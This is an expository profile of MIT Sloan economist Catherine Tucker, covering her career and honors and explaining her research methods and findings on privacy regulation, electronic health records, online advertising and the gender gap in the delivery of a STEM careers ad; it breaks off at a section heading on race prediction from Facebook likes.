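# Catherine Tucker: economist of digital markets, privacy and AI at MIT Sloan

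## Education, posts at MIT and honors

Catherine Tucker is an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, where she is the Sloan Distinguished Professor of Management and a Professor of Marketing. Her field is digital economics, the study of how markets change when people and firms store and send information as digital data. She mostly measures specific effects, such as how a privacy law affected the spread of hospital software, or whether an advertisement that follows people around the web makes them more likely to buy.

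She also heads the research group on digital economics and artificial intelligence (AI) at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organization that circulates economists' working papers. Her MIT Sloan faculty page, *Catherine Tucker*, lists her current posts, while speaker biographies often still include ones she has left.

### Oxford and Stanford

Tucker earned a BA in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Merton College, Oxford, in 1999 and moved to the United States the same year. She finished a PhD in economics at Stanford in 2005.

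Sources differ on who advised Tucker at Stanford. In her CV, Tucker (2022) names only Timothy Bresnahan, an economist who works on technology industries. On her NBER disclosure page, *Catherine Tucker*, she names four academic advisers: Bresnahan, Susan Athey, Steve Tadelis and Pat Bajari. Other biographies give Athey, Bresnahan and Liran Einav. These lists may not conflict, since a doctoral student has a main adviser, a committee and usually some informal help, but Einav is on neither of Tucker's own lists. She disclosed the four as possible conflicts of interest because all of them had also worked outside universities, as chief economists at Microsoft (Athey), eBay (Tadelis), the US Department of Justice (Bresnahan) and Amazon (Bajari).

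*Best 40-Under-40 Professor Catherine Tucker* (Everitt, 2014), a profile for the business-school news site Poets & Quants, reported that Bresnahan was the professor Tucker most admired, because he had inspired her to study "how technology shapes markets and, as a consequence, society".

She gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Catherine Tucker on Privacy, Antitrust, and the Value of Data* (2019). Her dissertation was about network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each user as others join. Economists cared about them at the time because of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, on which Bresnahan worked, but most were thinking of hardware and software. Tucker wanted to know whether sharing data could produce network effects too. To measure that, she needed an outside event that changed how much data was shared,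 and privacy laws turned out to be one of the biggest. A law that restricts sharing removes the network effect, so a researcher can see what difference it had been making. Privacy was at first just "a measurement tool" for her, but she eventually decided it was more interesting than network effects.

She recalled this well over a decade later, and people can make their own histories neater in retrospect. But her publications appeared in the same order. Her first journal article, in 2008, is on network effects in the adoption of a technology. Her second, with Amalia Miller in 2009, is on privacy protection and the spread of electronic medical records.

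### An economist in a marketing department

Marketing departments in business schools regularly hire people with economics doctorates. A large group of researchers in these departments study prices, advertising and buyers' choices with much the same statistical tools that economists use. During her job search, Tucker presented her work at eleven places between October 2004 and February 2005, according to a 2015 version of her CV. They included several business schools, Stanford's economics department and three branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. MIT Sloan hired her as an assistant professor of marketing from July 2005, and she has taught its course on pricing since 2006.

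The label fits most of her later work. In an earlier biography, also titled *Catherine Tucker*, MIT Sloan placed her research where marketing, the economics of technology, and law meet. Her 2022 CV lists 43 published or accepted papers. Eighteen are in marketing journals and ten are in *Management Science*, a general journal with its own marketing editors. The other fifteen are in economics, law, policy and information systems, including one in *Science*.

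In the 2019 interview, Tucker said she begins her courses with "a bit of marketing of marketing" because most educated people find advertising slightly distasteful. She also found it strange that lawyers had started to pronounce on competition in advertising without seeming to know that marketing scholars had studied the subject for decades.

According to her CV, Tucker held the Douglas Drane Career Development Chair in IT and Management, a named post for earlier-career MIT faculty, from July 2006. She became an associate professor in July 2011. In July 2012 she received tenure and a second chair of the same kind, the Mark Hyman Jr. Career Development Professorship. She became a full professor in July 2015, and that September she left the Hyman chair for the Sloan Distinguished Professorship, which she still holds. The NBER appointed her a faculty research fellow in May 2011 and promoted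 her to research associate in September 2012.

In 2012, Tucker became the first woman to hold tenure in MIT's marketing group. In the MIT Sloan Q&A *Meet new MIT Executive MBA Faculty Director, Catherine Tucker*, she called it "somewhat remarkable" that this had taken until then.

Tucker has run two programs at MIT Sloan, one of which was the occasion for that piece. She headed the marketing group in 2013–14 and became chair of the PhD program in July 2015. Later she became faculty director of the Executive MBA, a degree for experienced managers in which she had taught since 2012. MIT Sloan's announcement is undated, but she probably took up the Executive MBA post after January 2022, because her CV from that month doesn't list it and gives the PhD post with no end date. MIT Sloan now refers to both posts in the past tense, so she has since left them.

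Around 2018, Tucker founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab with Christian Catalini to study uses of blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, and was a visiting fellow at All Souls College, Oxford.

### Editorial posts

Tucker is a senior editor at *Marketing Science*, one of the main journals in her field. Journal editors choose a paper's referees and weigh their reports. An associate editor usually recommends whether to reject the paper, ask for changes or publish it, and a more senior editor decides. Business schools rely heavily on publications in a handful of journals when hiring and granting tenure, so these decisions affect careers as well as what the field reads.

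Her other editorships have ended. She was coeditor of *Quantitative Marketing and Economics*, a post that some biographies still list as current, and an associate editor at *Management Science*, the *Journal of Marketing Research* and *Marketing Science*. She has risen through the ranks at *Marketing Science*. In 2015 she was on its editorial review board, whose members regularly referee papers, and by 2022 she was an associate editor.

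### Honors

Most of Tucker's honors come from two organizations that also publish the journals she writes for. The American Marketing Association publishes the *Journal of Marketing Research*, and INFORMS (the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences) publishes *Marketing Science* and *Management Science*. So these prizes mainly reflect the judgment of other marketing academics, and most go to a single paper and all its authors.

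Tucker's largest award by value was a $502,000 CAREER grant, which the US National Science Foundation gave her in 2011 for her work on digital privacy. CAREER grants support faculty early in their careers. Some of the money went into advertising research. Lambrecht and Tucker (2013) credit the grant in a study that later won two prizes.

In 2012 Research!America, a nonprofit alliance that campaigns for medical research, gave Tucker and Miller its Garfield Economic Impact Award for "Can Healthcare Information Technology Save Babies?", their study of electronic medical records and newborn deaths. The University of Virginia, where Miller teaches, quoted the alliance's president as saying that the two had made a strong economic case for investing in research on such tools. Because the alliance campaigns for much the same cause, the award is weak evidence of the study's quality. The study's publication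 in the *Journal of Political Economy*, one of the most selective journals in economics, is better evidence.

Tucker's 2013 study with Anja Lambrecht, then at London Business School, is about retargeting, the practice of showing people ads based on what they looked at earlier. It won two awards from the American Marketing Association. The Paul E. Green Award recognized it as the article of the past year in the *Journal of Marketing Research* with the most potential to contribute to the practice of marketing research. (Tucker dates this prize to 2014, but the association's list of winners, *Paul E. Green/Vithala R. Rao Award*, has it under 2013, the year of the article.) In 2018 the paper won the William F. O'Dell Award, for the article from five years earlier that had made the most significant long-term contribution to marketing. The committee said, in a statement published by the American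 Marketing Association (2018), that the paper had led advertising agencies such as Havas Media, which had supplied the data, to begin questioning what they were recommending to clients. It added that the paper had also set off a series of academic studies of retargeting.

Tucker won the O'Dell Award again in 2020, this time with Eric Anderson, Song Lin and Duncan Simester, for "Harbingers of Failure" (2015). They found that some customers tend to buy new products that later flop, so their early purchases are a bad sign for a product. According to the American Marketing Association, which now calls the prize the *Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, the journal's editorial board votes on the finalists, usually about five, and three people without a conflict of interest pick the winner.

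The association's foundation also gave her the 2015 Erin Anderson Award, which goes to a woman who is emerging as a leading marketing scholar and has mentored others. Tucker received MIT Sloan's Jamieson Prize and its Teacher of the Year award for her teaching, both in 2013 according to her CV, though Everitt dates the second to 2014.

The remaining two honors on her MIT Sloan faculty page, a Long-Term Impact Award from the INFORMS Society for Marketing Science and a Donald Morrison Award for Long Term Impact, are almost certainly one prize under an old and a new name. Columbia Business School describes the older award as going to a marketing paper in an INFORMS journal "viewed to have made a significant long run impact" on the field, and the society uses the same phrase for the newer one in its call for nominations, *Don Morrison Long Term Impact Award*. The society now considers papers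 between six and ten years old, the same window it used for the 2018 prize, which covered papers from 2008 to 2012.

If so, Tucker has won this prize twice too. The 2018 award went to "Online Display Advertising: Targeting and Obtrusiveness", a 2011 paper with Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, which announced the award in *Research by Rotman School Marketing Faculty Honoured for Long Term Impact* (2018). The 2026 award went to "Algorithmic Bias?", a 2019 paper with Lambrecht on why fewer women than men saw an online ad for careers in science and technology. Compass Lexecon, a consulting firm that Lambrecht advises, announced it in *Anja Lambrecht Receives INFORMS 2026 Donald G. Morrison Long-Term Impact Award* (2026).

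Under the 2024 rules, a paper needed at least 150 Google Scholar citations to be eligible, and the society then put the eligible papers to a vote. This process is a decent measure of how much marketing academics have read and used a paper, but a poor measure of whether its findings have held up. The voters already knew Tucker, who had served as the society's vice president for education from 2019 to 2021, between her two wins. "Algorithmic Bias?" also did not win on its first try. It was a finalist in 2025 but lost to a paper by Raluca Ursu on how the order of search results affects what people buy.

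## Studies of privacy rules, health records and online advertising

Tucker used privacy laws as a measurement tool. Legislatures pass these laws at different times, and only in some places, so an economist can treat them as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects some people or firms and not others. They are not true experiments, because no government would choose at random which hospitals a privacy law covers.

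The standard tool for analyzing one is difference-in-differences. Comparing the same places before and after a law is not enough, because other things change over time as well. Comparing places with and without the law is not enough either, because they may have differed all along. So the economist makes both comparisons and subtracts:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

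The second bracket estimates how the affected group would have changed without the law. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Researchers can't check this assumption directly, because they can't observe what the affected group would have done without the law, and much of the work in Tucker's papers goes into making the assumption believable.

### European rules and online ads

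Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, studied the European Union's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, France and Germany put it into national law between December 2003 and June 2004. Among other things, it required websites to tell visitors about cookies, which are small files that a website leaves on a visitor's computer, and web bugs, which are invisible one-pixel tags that track visitors from page to page. Advertisers used both to find out what people had been looking at. Lawyers disagreed about whether visitors also had to agree first.

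The data came from a market research company that had run a small experiment on each of 9,596 advertising campaigns in ten countries between 2001 and 2008. The company took people in a campaign's target audience, showed about half of them the ad and the rest a placebo ad, usually for a nonprofit, and asked everyone how likely they were to buy the product. Across all the campaigns, 3.3 million people answered. If 38% of those who saw an ad said they were likely to buy, compared with 36% of the others, the ad had a lift of two percentage points.

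Goldfarb and Tucker wanted to know what the laws did to this lift. These are the raw averages, in percentage points:

| | Before the laws | After the laws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift from ads in the EU countries | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Lift from ads elsewhere | 1.6 | 1.7 | +0.1 |

Difference-in-differences gives −2.8 − 0.1 = −2.9 points. On these figures European ads lost nearly all of their effect.

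The paper's main estimate is smaller, because raw averages lump together campaigns for very different products and audiences. Goldfarb and Tucker therefore ran a regression that compares people within the same campaign. For Europe it has roughly this form:

intent to buy = a × (saw the ad) + b × (saw the ad while a law was in force) + personal traits + campaign average + error

Here *a* is the lift without a law and *b* is the change in lift with one. They estimated *a* at 2.56 points and *b* at −1.67, a loss of 65%. Adding the other countries barely changed the result (a loss of 1.71 points out of 2.63).

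The 65% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.3 to 3.1 points, from a modest reduction in the ads' effect to its complete loss. Only about a fifth of the data came from before the laws. Just one campaign was running when a law took effect, so the before and after figures describe different ads. Goldfarb and Tucker checked that European advertisers had not changed how often they used video, interactive features or large formats relative to advertisers elsewhere, but the ads may have changed in ways the data do not record.

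Their best evidence comes from people who browsed across borders. The lift from ads rose from 1.8 to 3.0 points for Europeans on sites outside Europe, but fell from 3.2 points to slightly below zero for non-Europeans on European sites. So the change seems to have come from the websites rather than the people. If Europeans had become more cynical about advertising, ads on American sites should have stopped working on them too. Something else that affected European sites at the same time as the law could still have caused the change, but the main estimate assumes that nothing did.

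On general-interest sites, such as news and games, the estimated loss was nearly six points, as large as the entire lift. On sites about a particular subject, such as cars or parenting, it was 0.9 points of a 2.2-point lift, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because someone reading a website about cruises has shown an interest in cruises, while the publisher of a news site knows little about its readers unless it tracks them.

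Small ads lost 2.4 points of their 3.2-point lift, while ads bigger than half a page had no measurable loss. Plain banners also lost most of their lift. Ads with video, sound or interactive features seemed to do better, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Goldfarb and Tucker speculated that privacy rules might push advertisers toward larger and more obtrusive ads, which can get attention without being relevant.

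These results measure what people said they would buy, since the authors had no data on purchases, ad prices or websites' income. They roughly estimated that if the United States adopted similar rules and advertisers cut spending in line with the lost effect, annual spending on this kind of advertising would fall from $8 billion to $2.8 billion. They called such figures worst cases, because prices and advertisers' habits would adjust.

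### Hospitals and electronic records

Tucker's earlier study of hospitals, *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008), examined how state privacy laws affected the spread of electronic medical records. It is a draft of the paper that *Management Science* published in 2009. The effect is harder to predict here because the laws could encourage hospitals to buy the software by reassuring patients, or discourage them by making it expensive to exchange records, which is one of the main reasons to have the software.

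By 2002 about half the American states had laws that stopped hospitals from disclosing patient information without the patient's permission. Miller and Tucker matched these laws with the software purchases of 2,910 hospitals up to 2005. They also counted 19 changes to the state laws from 1996 on, 15 of which reduced protection. A simple comparison suggests that the privacy rules slowed adoption of the software. The University of Virginia reported that adoption grew by 21% in states that removed their rules and by 11% over the same years in states that kept them.

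Comparing states is difficult because they choose their own laws. Well-off, well-organized patients might get a privacy law passed and also live near hospitals with money to spend on computers, which could make a harmful law look harmless or even helpful. The draft shows something like this in a plain comparison of hospitals in 2005, where those in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records.

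To get around this, Miller and Tucker used instrumental variables, which make a law more or less likely but have no other connection with the outcome. Their instruments were the share of a state's residents who had signed up for the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketers, and the state's political resistance to a federal identity-card law. Both plausibly reflect a local taste for privacy, and neither has much to do with hospital software. Based only on the variation in laws that these measures could explain, they found in the published version that privacy laws cut adoption by 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall, according to INFORMS's *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009).

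The result depends heavily on the instruments. In the draft, adding them changes the estimated effect from positive to negative, and the new estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than economists usually like. The estimate is wrong if people who sign up for Do Not Call lists also tend to live near hospitals that buy less software for some other reason. Miller and Tucker looked for such links and found little sign of them. They also ran the same test on monitors for intensive care units. Hospitals rarely store or send data from these monitors, so privacy laws should not matter. They found no significant effect, though they admitted that the estimate was imprecise.

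Miller and Tucker's explanation for the laws' effect draws on network effects, which Tucker had studied in her dissertation. A hospital gains more from electronic records if its neighbors have them too, because it can then look up an emergency patient's history or send test results to a specialist. In states without privacy laws, one hospital's adoption raised the chance that a neighbor would adopt by about 7%. In states with such laws, Miller and Tucker detected no such effect. Hospitals there also paid less attention to whether their software was compatible with their neighbors'. Both results fit the idea that hospitals buy records systems partly to share records, and that the laws made sharing less worthwhile.

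Privacy advocates criticized the study. Silva (2009), in *EMR adoption higher in states with fewer privacy rules*, quoted Deborah Peel of the Patient Privacy Rights Foundation, who called it a fallacy that state laws differed vastly and blamed slow adoption on cost and badly designed systems. Deven McGraw of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that the data were old and that the study ignored funding and business value, which hospitals themselves put first. She called the study "not of much value" in Computerwoche's *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*.

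McGraw's criticism was partly unfair. The draft controls for each hospital's size, age and patient numbers, and it uses instruments because other factors might be involved. But her point about timing was good. Congress had just set aside about $20 billion to get doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, and an estimate from the years before that money might not carry over. Tucker told Silva that states needed "a lot more coordination", so that hospitals would not have to customize their systems for a patchwork of rules. She was not calling for the laws to be repealed. A month later, Miller complained that privacy advocates "don't talk about the tradeoffs".

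A more serious challenge came from researchers who distinguished between kinds of privacy law. Miller and Tucker had treated a state as either having a privacy law or not; when they tried separating strong laws from weak ones, the difference was not significant. In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) used data from 2004 to 2009 on health information exchanges, the regional projects through which hospitals share records. They compared states by the mix of privacy rules and financial incentives in their laws. Alessandro Acquisti told Carnegie Mellon University that researchers should not treat regulation "coarsely, as a binary, yes/no variable", and Idris Adjerid told the University of Michigan School of Information that more privacy regulation does not always impede innovation. This does not overturn the 2009 estimate of 24%,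 which concerns a different technology and is an average over many laws, but it does mean that legislators can't assume every privacy law would have that effect.

### Records and newborn deaths

In *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?*, Miller and Tucker (2011) studied whether electronic records, whose spread privacy laws may slow, help patients. They measured deaths in the first 28 days of life. About 18,000 American babies a year died this early, many after high-risk pregnancies, in which doctors need to follow test results closely. Birth and death certificates also cover everyone, whereas hospital admissions cover only people who are already ill.

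They followed 2,525 counties from 1995 to 2006 and compared each county with itself as its hospitals computerized, controlling for national trends and many characteristics of mothers, pregnancies and hospitals. A 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records was associated with 16 fewer deaths per 100,000 live births, about 3% of the average rate. At a rough estimate, the software cost $531,000 for each baby saved.

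This comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changed in a county when its hospitals bought the software. A hospital that starts to take on riskier pregnancies may buy more technology and also see more deaths, which would make the software look worse than it is. The software would look better than it is if a county grew richer, since it may then have both better-equipped hospitals and healthier mothers.

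Deaths linked to prematurity and complications of pregnancy fell, while deaths from accidents, sudden infant death syndrome and congenital defects did not, as would be expected if better monitoring was the cause. Miller and Tucker then used the state privacy laws as an instrument, since the laws had affected which hospitals bought the software. This method produced a larger estimated benefit, with greater gains for Black and Hispanic babies and for babies whose mothers were unmarried or had less education.

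Using the laws in this way assumes that they affect newborns only through hospital software. They might also make pregnant women more willing to tell a doctor about drug use or an infection. If so, the laws would save some babies directly, a benefit that neither paper measures, and the method would understate the software's effect. Together, the papers suggest that privacy laws can lead to deaths by slowing the adoption of useful technology, but they don't measure the laws' net effect on health.

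### Bitcoin, pizza and the privacy paradox

People say in surveys that they care about privacy but then give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Tucker was able to study it through an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned what each participant received, so they did not have to assume parallel trends.

In October 2014 a project at MIT offered Bitcoin to all 4,494 of the university's undergraduates. Tucker, Susan Athey and Christian Catalini built tests of privacy into the sign-up process and circulated the results in 2017. The paper has since appeared in a journal as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), with Alex Moehring as a fourth author.

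In the best-known test, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

Two other tests concerned the digital wallet each student needed to hold the Bitcoin. Wallets differed in how far they exposed transactions to companies, the public or the government. Athey and colleagues shuffled the order in which the wallets appeared, and this trivial change affected which ones students picked, often against their stated preferences. They also showed some students reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection, and those students then did less to avoid surveillance. People seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy", Athey told Stanford News (2017).

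The students' willingness to give up their friends' email addresses for pizza doesn't show how much people value privacy in general. Giving up friends' data affects the students less than giving up their own, and an email address is not very sensitive, especially among students at the same university. MIT undergraduates trying out a new currency are also an unusual group. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) rejects the premise and argues that people only appear to give their privacy away for free.

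The wallet results are probably the more useful ones for policy. If the order of a list can override what people say they want, a law that only requires companies to give notice and offer a choice will protect few people. Athey and colleagues make this point about "notice and choice", the basis of many American privacy policies. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, in *Designing Consent*, found something similar when they varied the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted users toward whatever was easier to reach, and many closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. One could use these findings to argue for stricter rules on defaults and design as easily as for leaving companies alone.

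The experiment also links Tucker's privacy research to the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, which she and Catalini founded about four years later. (The lab lists both on its founding team, although Catalini's entry calls him "the founder".) The lab uses economics and computer science to study markets that run on cryptography and financial incentives instead of a central operator. Someone has to decide who can see what in such a market, and the lab includes privacy, along with monetary and fiscal policy, among the policies that these digital economies need.

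The same Bitcoin giveaway also led to research on how technologies spread. Some students who would normally have been among the first to try Bitcoin got it later than their peers. Catalini says in *Digital assets, tokenization, stablecoins, and AI* that these students were more likely to reject it, and that their rejection put other people off too. The lab's research list includes a 2023 article by Tucker and Alexander Marthews on what blockchain can and can't do for marketing and privacy.

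### Costs, benefits and later European law

The early papers measure how privacy rules made ads less effective and slowed hospitals' adoption of a technology that might have helped patients. They don't measure the value of privacy itself, such as a patient's relief that an employer will never see a diagnosis, so they don't show that privacy rules only do harm, though readers often take them to. The hospital study could have found that the laws encouraged adoption by reassuring patients. But the papers miss any benefit, however large, that changes neither software purchases nor answers to an ad survey.

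Goldfarb and Tucker wrote that the costs of privacy rules "must be weighed against the potential benefits to consumers", citing a possible right to privacy and people's dislike of sharing personal details with strangers. Miller said something similar about the hospital study. She told the University of Virginia that choosing the right amount of privacy would require numbers for both costs and benefits, "and those haven't been well quantified".

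The imbalance still matters, because people tend to give more weight to a cost with a precise figure than to a benefit nobody has measured. In *Regulating Behavioral Ads*, a review of the economics of targeted advertising, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti argue that the field must move from "narrow micro-level effects" to studying everyone the rules affect. The 2011 study is open to this criticism. It shows that ads became less persuasive, which is bad for the advertiser, but whether that was bad for the people who saw the ads depends on whether they would have been glad they made the purchase.

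It also left open what happens to the websites, a question economists were still studying fifteen years later. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (2026) starts from the concern that limits on tracking could ruin news sites that depend on advertising, and cites Goldfarb and Tucker for the premise that tracking makes ads more effective.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and covers nearly all uses of personal data, has since provided a bigger natural experiment. According to the Marketing Science Institute's *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Online Consumer Behavior?*, the law at first "somewhat" reduced online activity and its economic results, especially where people arrived through display ads and emails, the personalized kinds of marketing it was aimed at. This is consistent with the 2011 paper, though the effect sounds much milder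 than a 65% loss. The two results are hard to compare because the GDPR result concerns what people did online, while the 2011 result concerns what they told a survey they would buy. The institute also warned that the effects could grow as enforcement and compliance improved.

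## From advertising algorithms to the economics of AI

Besides studying what happens when advertisers lose data about people, Tucker worked with Anja Lambrecht to study what happens when they use it. Their 2013 paper, "When Does Retargeting Work?", drew on a field experiment by an online travel company. People who had looked at products on the company's website later saw either a general ad for the company or one showing the products they had viewed. Surprisingly, the personalized ads did worse on average. They no longer did worse among people who had since visited a review site, a visit that suggested they now had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

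In that experiment, the company controlled who saw which ad, whereas an algorithm did so in their next well-known study, which won the 2026 award.

### An ad for science careers

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The website ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries, with a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". In every country, it asked Facebook to show the ad to both men and women over 18. It offered at most 20 cents per click, and later raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the ad had reached too few people.

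Facebook showed the ad to over 20% more men than women. The table below counts every showing, including repeats to the same person. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so these figures may understate the gap in how many people it reached:

| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Men's excess | Clicks per 1,000 showings (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1.5 / 1.8 |
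| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 1.3 / 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 1.2 / 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 1.5 / 2.1 |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 1.6 / 2.1 |

Other researchers had already found patterns like this but could not say what caused them. Lambrecht and Tucker tested the possible causes one at a time.

The women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than the men did, so an algorithm looking for clicks would not have learned from them that women ignore such ads. Facebook also had plenty of women to show it to. They made up 54% of its American users, and its advertising tool counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, against 26 million men.

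The algorithm might also have picked up local prejudice about women's work. If so, the gap should have been wider in countries where women have fewer opportunities. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's employment, women's schooling, a World Bank index of equality and national income, and none of these made a significant difference to how many women the ad reached. Missing data weaken this test, because the equality index covered only 42 countries and countries without data were grouped with those that scored low. When Lambrecht and Tucker counted showings instead of people, the gap was significantly wider where more women worked and significantly narrower where more girls attended secondary school. Prejudice doesn't explain that pattern very well, but the data don't rule it out as a partial cause.

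They also considered whether the algorithm was trying to get the same number of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad to fewer women because women were more likely to click when they saw it. They rejected this because clicks varied a lot between age groups, but that comparison can't show whether the algorithm was balancing men against women. Within most age groups, men and women clicked almost the same number of times (413 and 414 at ages 45–54), and the totals were 3,570 for men and 3,507 for women. This may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

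Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is that women cost more to reach. Each time someone loads a page, Facebook runs an auction among advertisers who want to reach that person, and it considers how likely the person is to click. Suppose the careers website bids 20 cents for anyone, while a clothing shop bids 15 cents for a young man and 25 cents for a young woman. If their ads are equally likely to get a click, the website wins the auction for the man and loses the one for the woman. The shop bids more for the woman because it values her more as a customer, and neither advertiser wants to keep women out of science.

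To check this, the authors collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each group in each country. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. They also had data from a retailer whose female visitors were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart after clicking an ad, which would justify paying more for women's clicks. The website itself paid almost exactly the same for men's and women's clicks, about 12 cents. That also fits the explanation, since an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid loses more of the auctions for people who are more expensive to reach, rather than paying more for them.

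Across age groups, the difference in recommended bids only partly matches the difference in how often men and women saw the ad. Facebook recommended bidding about 12 cents more for women than for men at ages 25–34 and 10 cents more at 35–44, where the gap in showings was large, and only about 1 cent more at 18–24, where the gap was smallest. But at 45–54 it recommended only 3 cents more, and men still saw the ad 37% more often.

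Smaller tests in the United States gave similar results. Men got more showings than women on Google's ad network (38,000 to 26,817), on Twitter (66,243 to 52,363) and especially on Instagram (9,595 to 1,560). Women's clicks cost far more than men's on Instagram ($1.74 against 95 cents), but it was also the only platform where men clicked more often than women, so price may not have been the only reason for the gap. Each test was a single campaign costing between $100 and $181.

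Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, later ran 101 campaigns, each aimed at one high school, and found that the ads were shown to girls 24 fewer times than to boys on average. (Two of the researchers are also Tucker's coauthors on a paper about apps for young children, which MIT Sloan lists as forthcoming.) The result supports Lambrecht and Tucker's basic finding but doesn't clearly support their explanation. In their price data, girls aged 13 to 17 were no more expensive to reach than boys, and teenagers rarely control a household's spending.

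The main weakness is that Lambrecht and Tucker never saw the algorithm or the competing bids. They also did not randomly vary the price of reaching women to see whether the gap changed, and they tested only one ad. They admitted that their account was "suggestive rather than conclusive" and that they could not say how biased the algorithm itself might be.

Tucker has sometimes been less cautious. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, she said the problem would affect ads for anything from housing to shoes, because "a cost-minimizing algorithm will choose not to show ads to [women]". That is a reasonable prediction from the theory, but the study didn't test it.

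If the explanation is right, it undermines Gary Becker's argument that competition should gradually reduce discrimination. Becker reasoned that an unprejudiced employer can cheaply hire the people others reject. In Lambrecht and Tucker's case, women lose out because they cost more to reach, so an advertiser with no preference between men and women saves money by reaching fewer women.

It also makes the problem harder to regulate. Publishing the algorithm's code would reveal only that it is designed to keep advertisers' costs down. An advertiser could fix the imbalance by buying separate campaigns for men and women, but when the authors tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules against employment discrimination barred job-related ads that excluded one sex. The authors suggested that platforms could offer to spread an ad evenly across groups. Either the advertiser would then pay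 more to reach the extra women, or the platform would give up higher bids from shops.

### Five falling costs

The job-ad study traces an unequal outcome to ordinary prices. Tucker and Avi Goldfarb take the same approach to digital technology in general in *Digital Economics*, their survey of the field (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019). They argue that economists can start from existing models and ask what happens when certain costs fall close to zero, without needing a fundamentally new theory. The survey covers five such costs.

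The first is the cost of searching. Early studies found that books and CDs were cheaper online, as one would expect when shoppers can easily compare prices. But prices for the same item still varied a lot between sellers. Sellers can decide what is easy to find, for instance by hiding shipping fees until the last page.

Copying a digital product costs almost nothing, and one person's use doesn't reduce anyone else's. This changes how firms set prices. Suppose one viewer values an action film at $10 and a romance at $2, and another viewer values them the other way round. Selling the films separately for $10 each brings in $20, while selling them as a pair for $12 brings in $24. A seller of physical goods would have to pay to make the extra copies, but a digital seller can bundle thousands of titles, as Netflix and Spotify do.

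Distance still matters online, although some writers predicted it wouldn't because transporting information is nearly free too. It matters less on eBay than in ordinary trade. But people buy fewer books from Amazon when a large bookstore opens nearby, and they visit more websites from neighboring countries than from distant ones, probably because neighbors have similar tastes.

Goldfarb and Tucker found little evidence that companies use cheap tracking to charge each customer as much as he or she is willing to pay, though economists had expected this. Many online services are free and instead use what they know about people to sell personalized advertising, which is why so much of Tucker's work is about ads.

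The last cost is verifying who someone is and whether they can be trusted. In Tanzania, phones can confirm a customer's identity so cheaply that some people deposit their cash after work, walk home and withdraw it there, to avoid being robbed on the way. Online ratings let strangers trade, but they miss some bad experiences because unhappy eBay buyers often leave the site without rating the seller.

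The survey puts the job-ad study under this last heading because an advertiser can discriminate online only if someone can tell who the users are. It describes the study's result as discrimination "for innocent reasons" and treats the price explanation as established, which goes further than the study did.

The framework is useful for organizing a large literature and deciding where to look for effects, but less useful for predicting them. In most of the survey's examples, the simple prediction from a lower cost turned out to be wrong or incomplete, as Goldfarb and Tucker acknowledge in their conclusion.

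### When data outlives the bargain

Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans have described AI as lowering another cost, that of prediction. They edited *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an NBER volume for which Tucker wrote the chapter "Privacy, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence".

Her opening example is an app that helps people find their parked cars. The driver takes a photo, the app records the location, and the driver gets a useful service in exchange for a little data. But storage is so cheap that the photo may still exist after the driver dies. A company can also use it for something nobody had in mind when it was taken. For example, a health insurer might use parking habits to set premiums ten years later. The photo may also show the faces and license plates of other people, who never agreed to any of this.

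Tucker calls these problems persistence, repurposing and spillovers. All three make it harder to treat privacy as a choice each person makes by weighing harms and benefits. The driver can't weigh uses that don't exist yet, and has no particular reason to weigh the harm to passers-by. AI makes these problems worse because better prediction gives companies more reasons to keep old data and more ways to learn about one person from data about another.

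Genetic data has all three problems, since it stays accurate for life, has many possible uses and reveals things about relatives. Goldfarb and Tucker cite Miller and Tucker's earlier finding that laws giving patients control over disclosure encouraged the use of personalized medicine, while laws requiring consent discouraged it. So the details of a privacy rule matter a great deal, and Adjerid and his colleagues had made a similar point about Tucker's earlier work on hospitals.

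### Guessing race from Facebook likes

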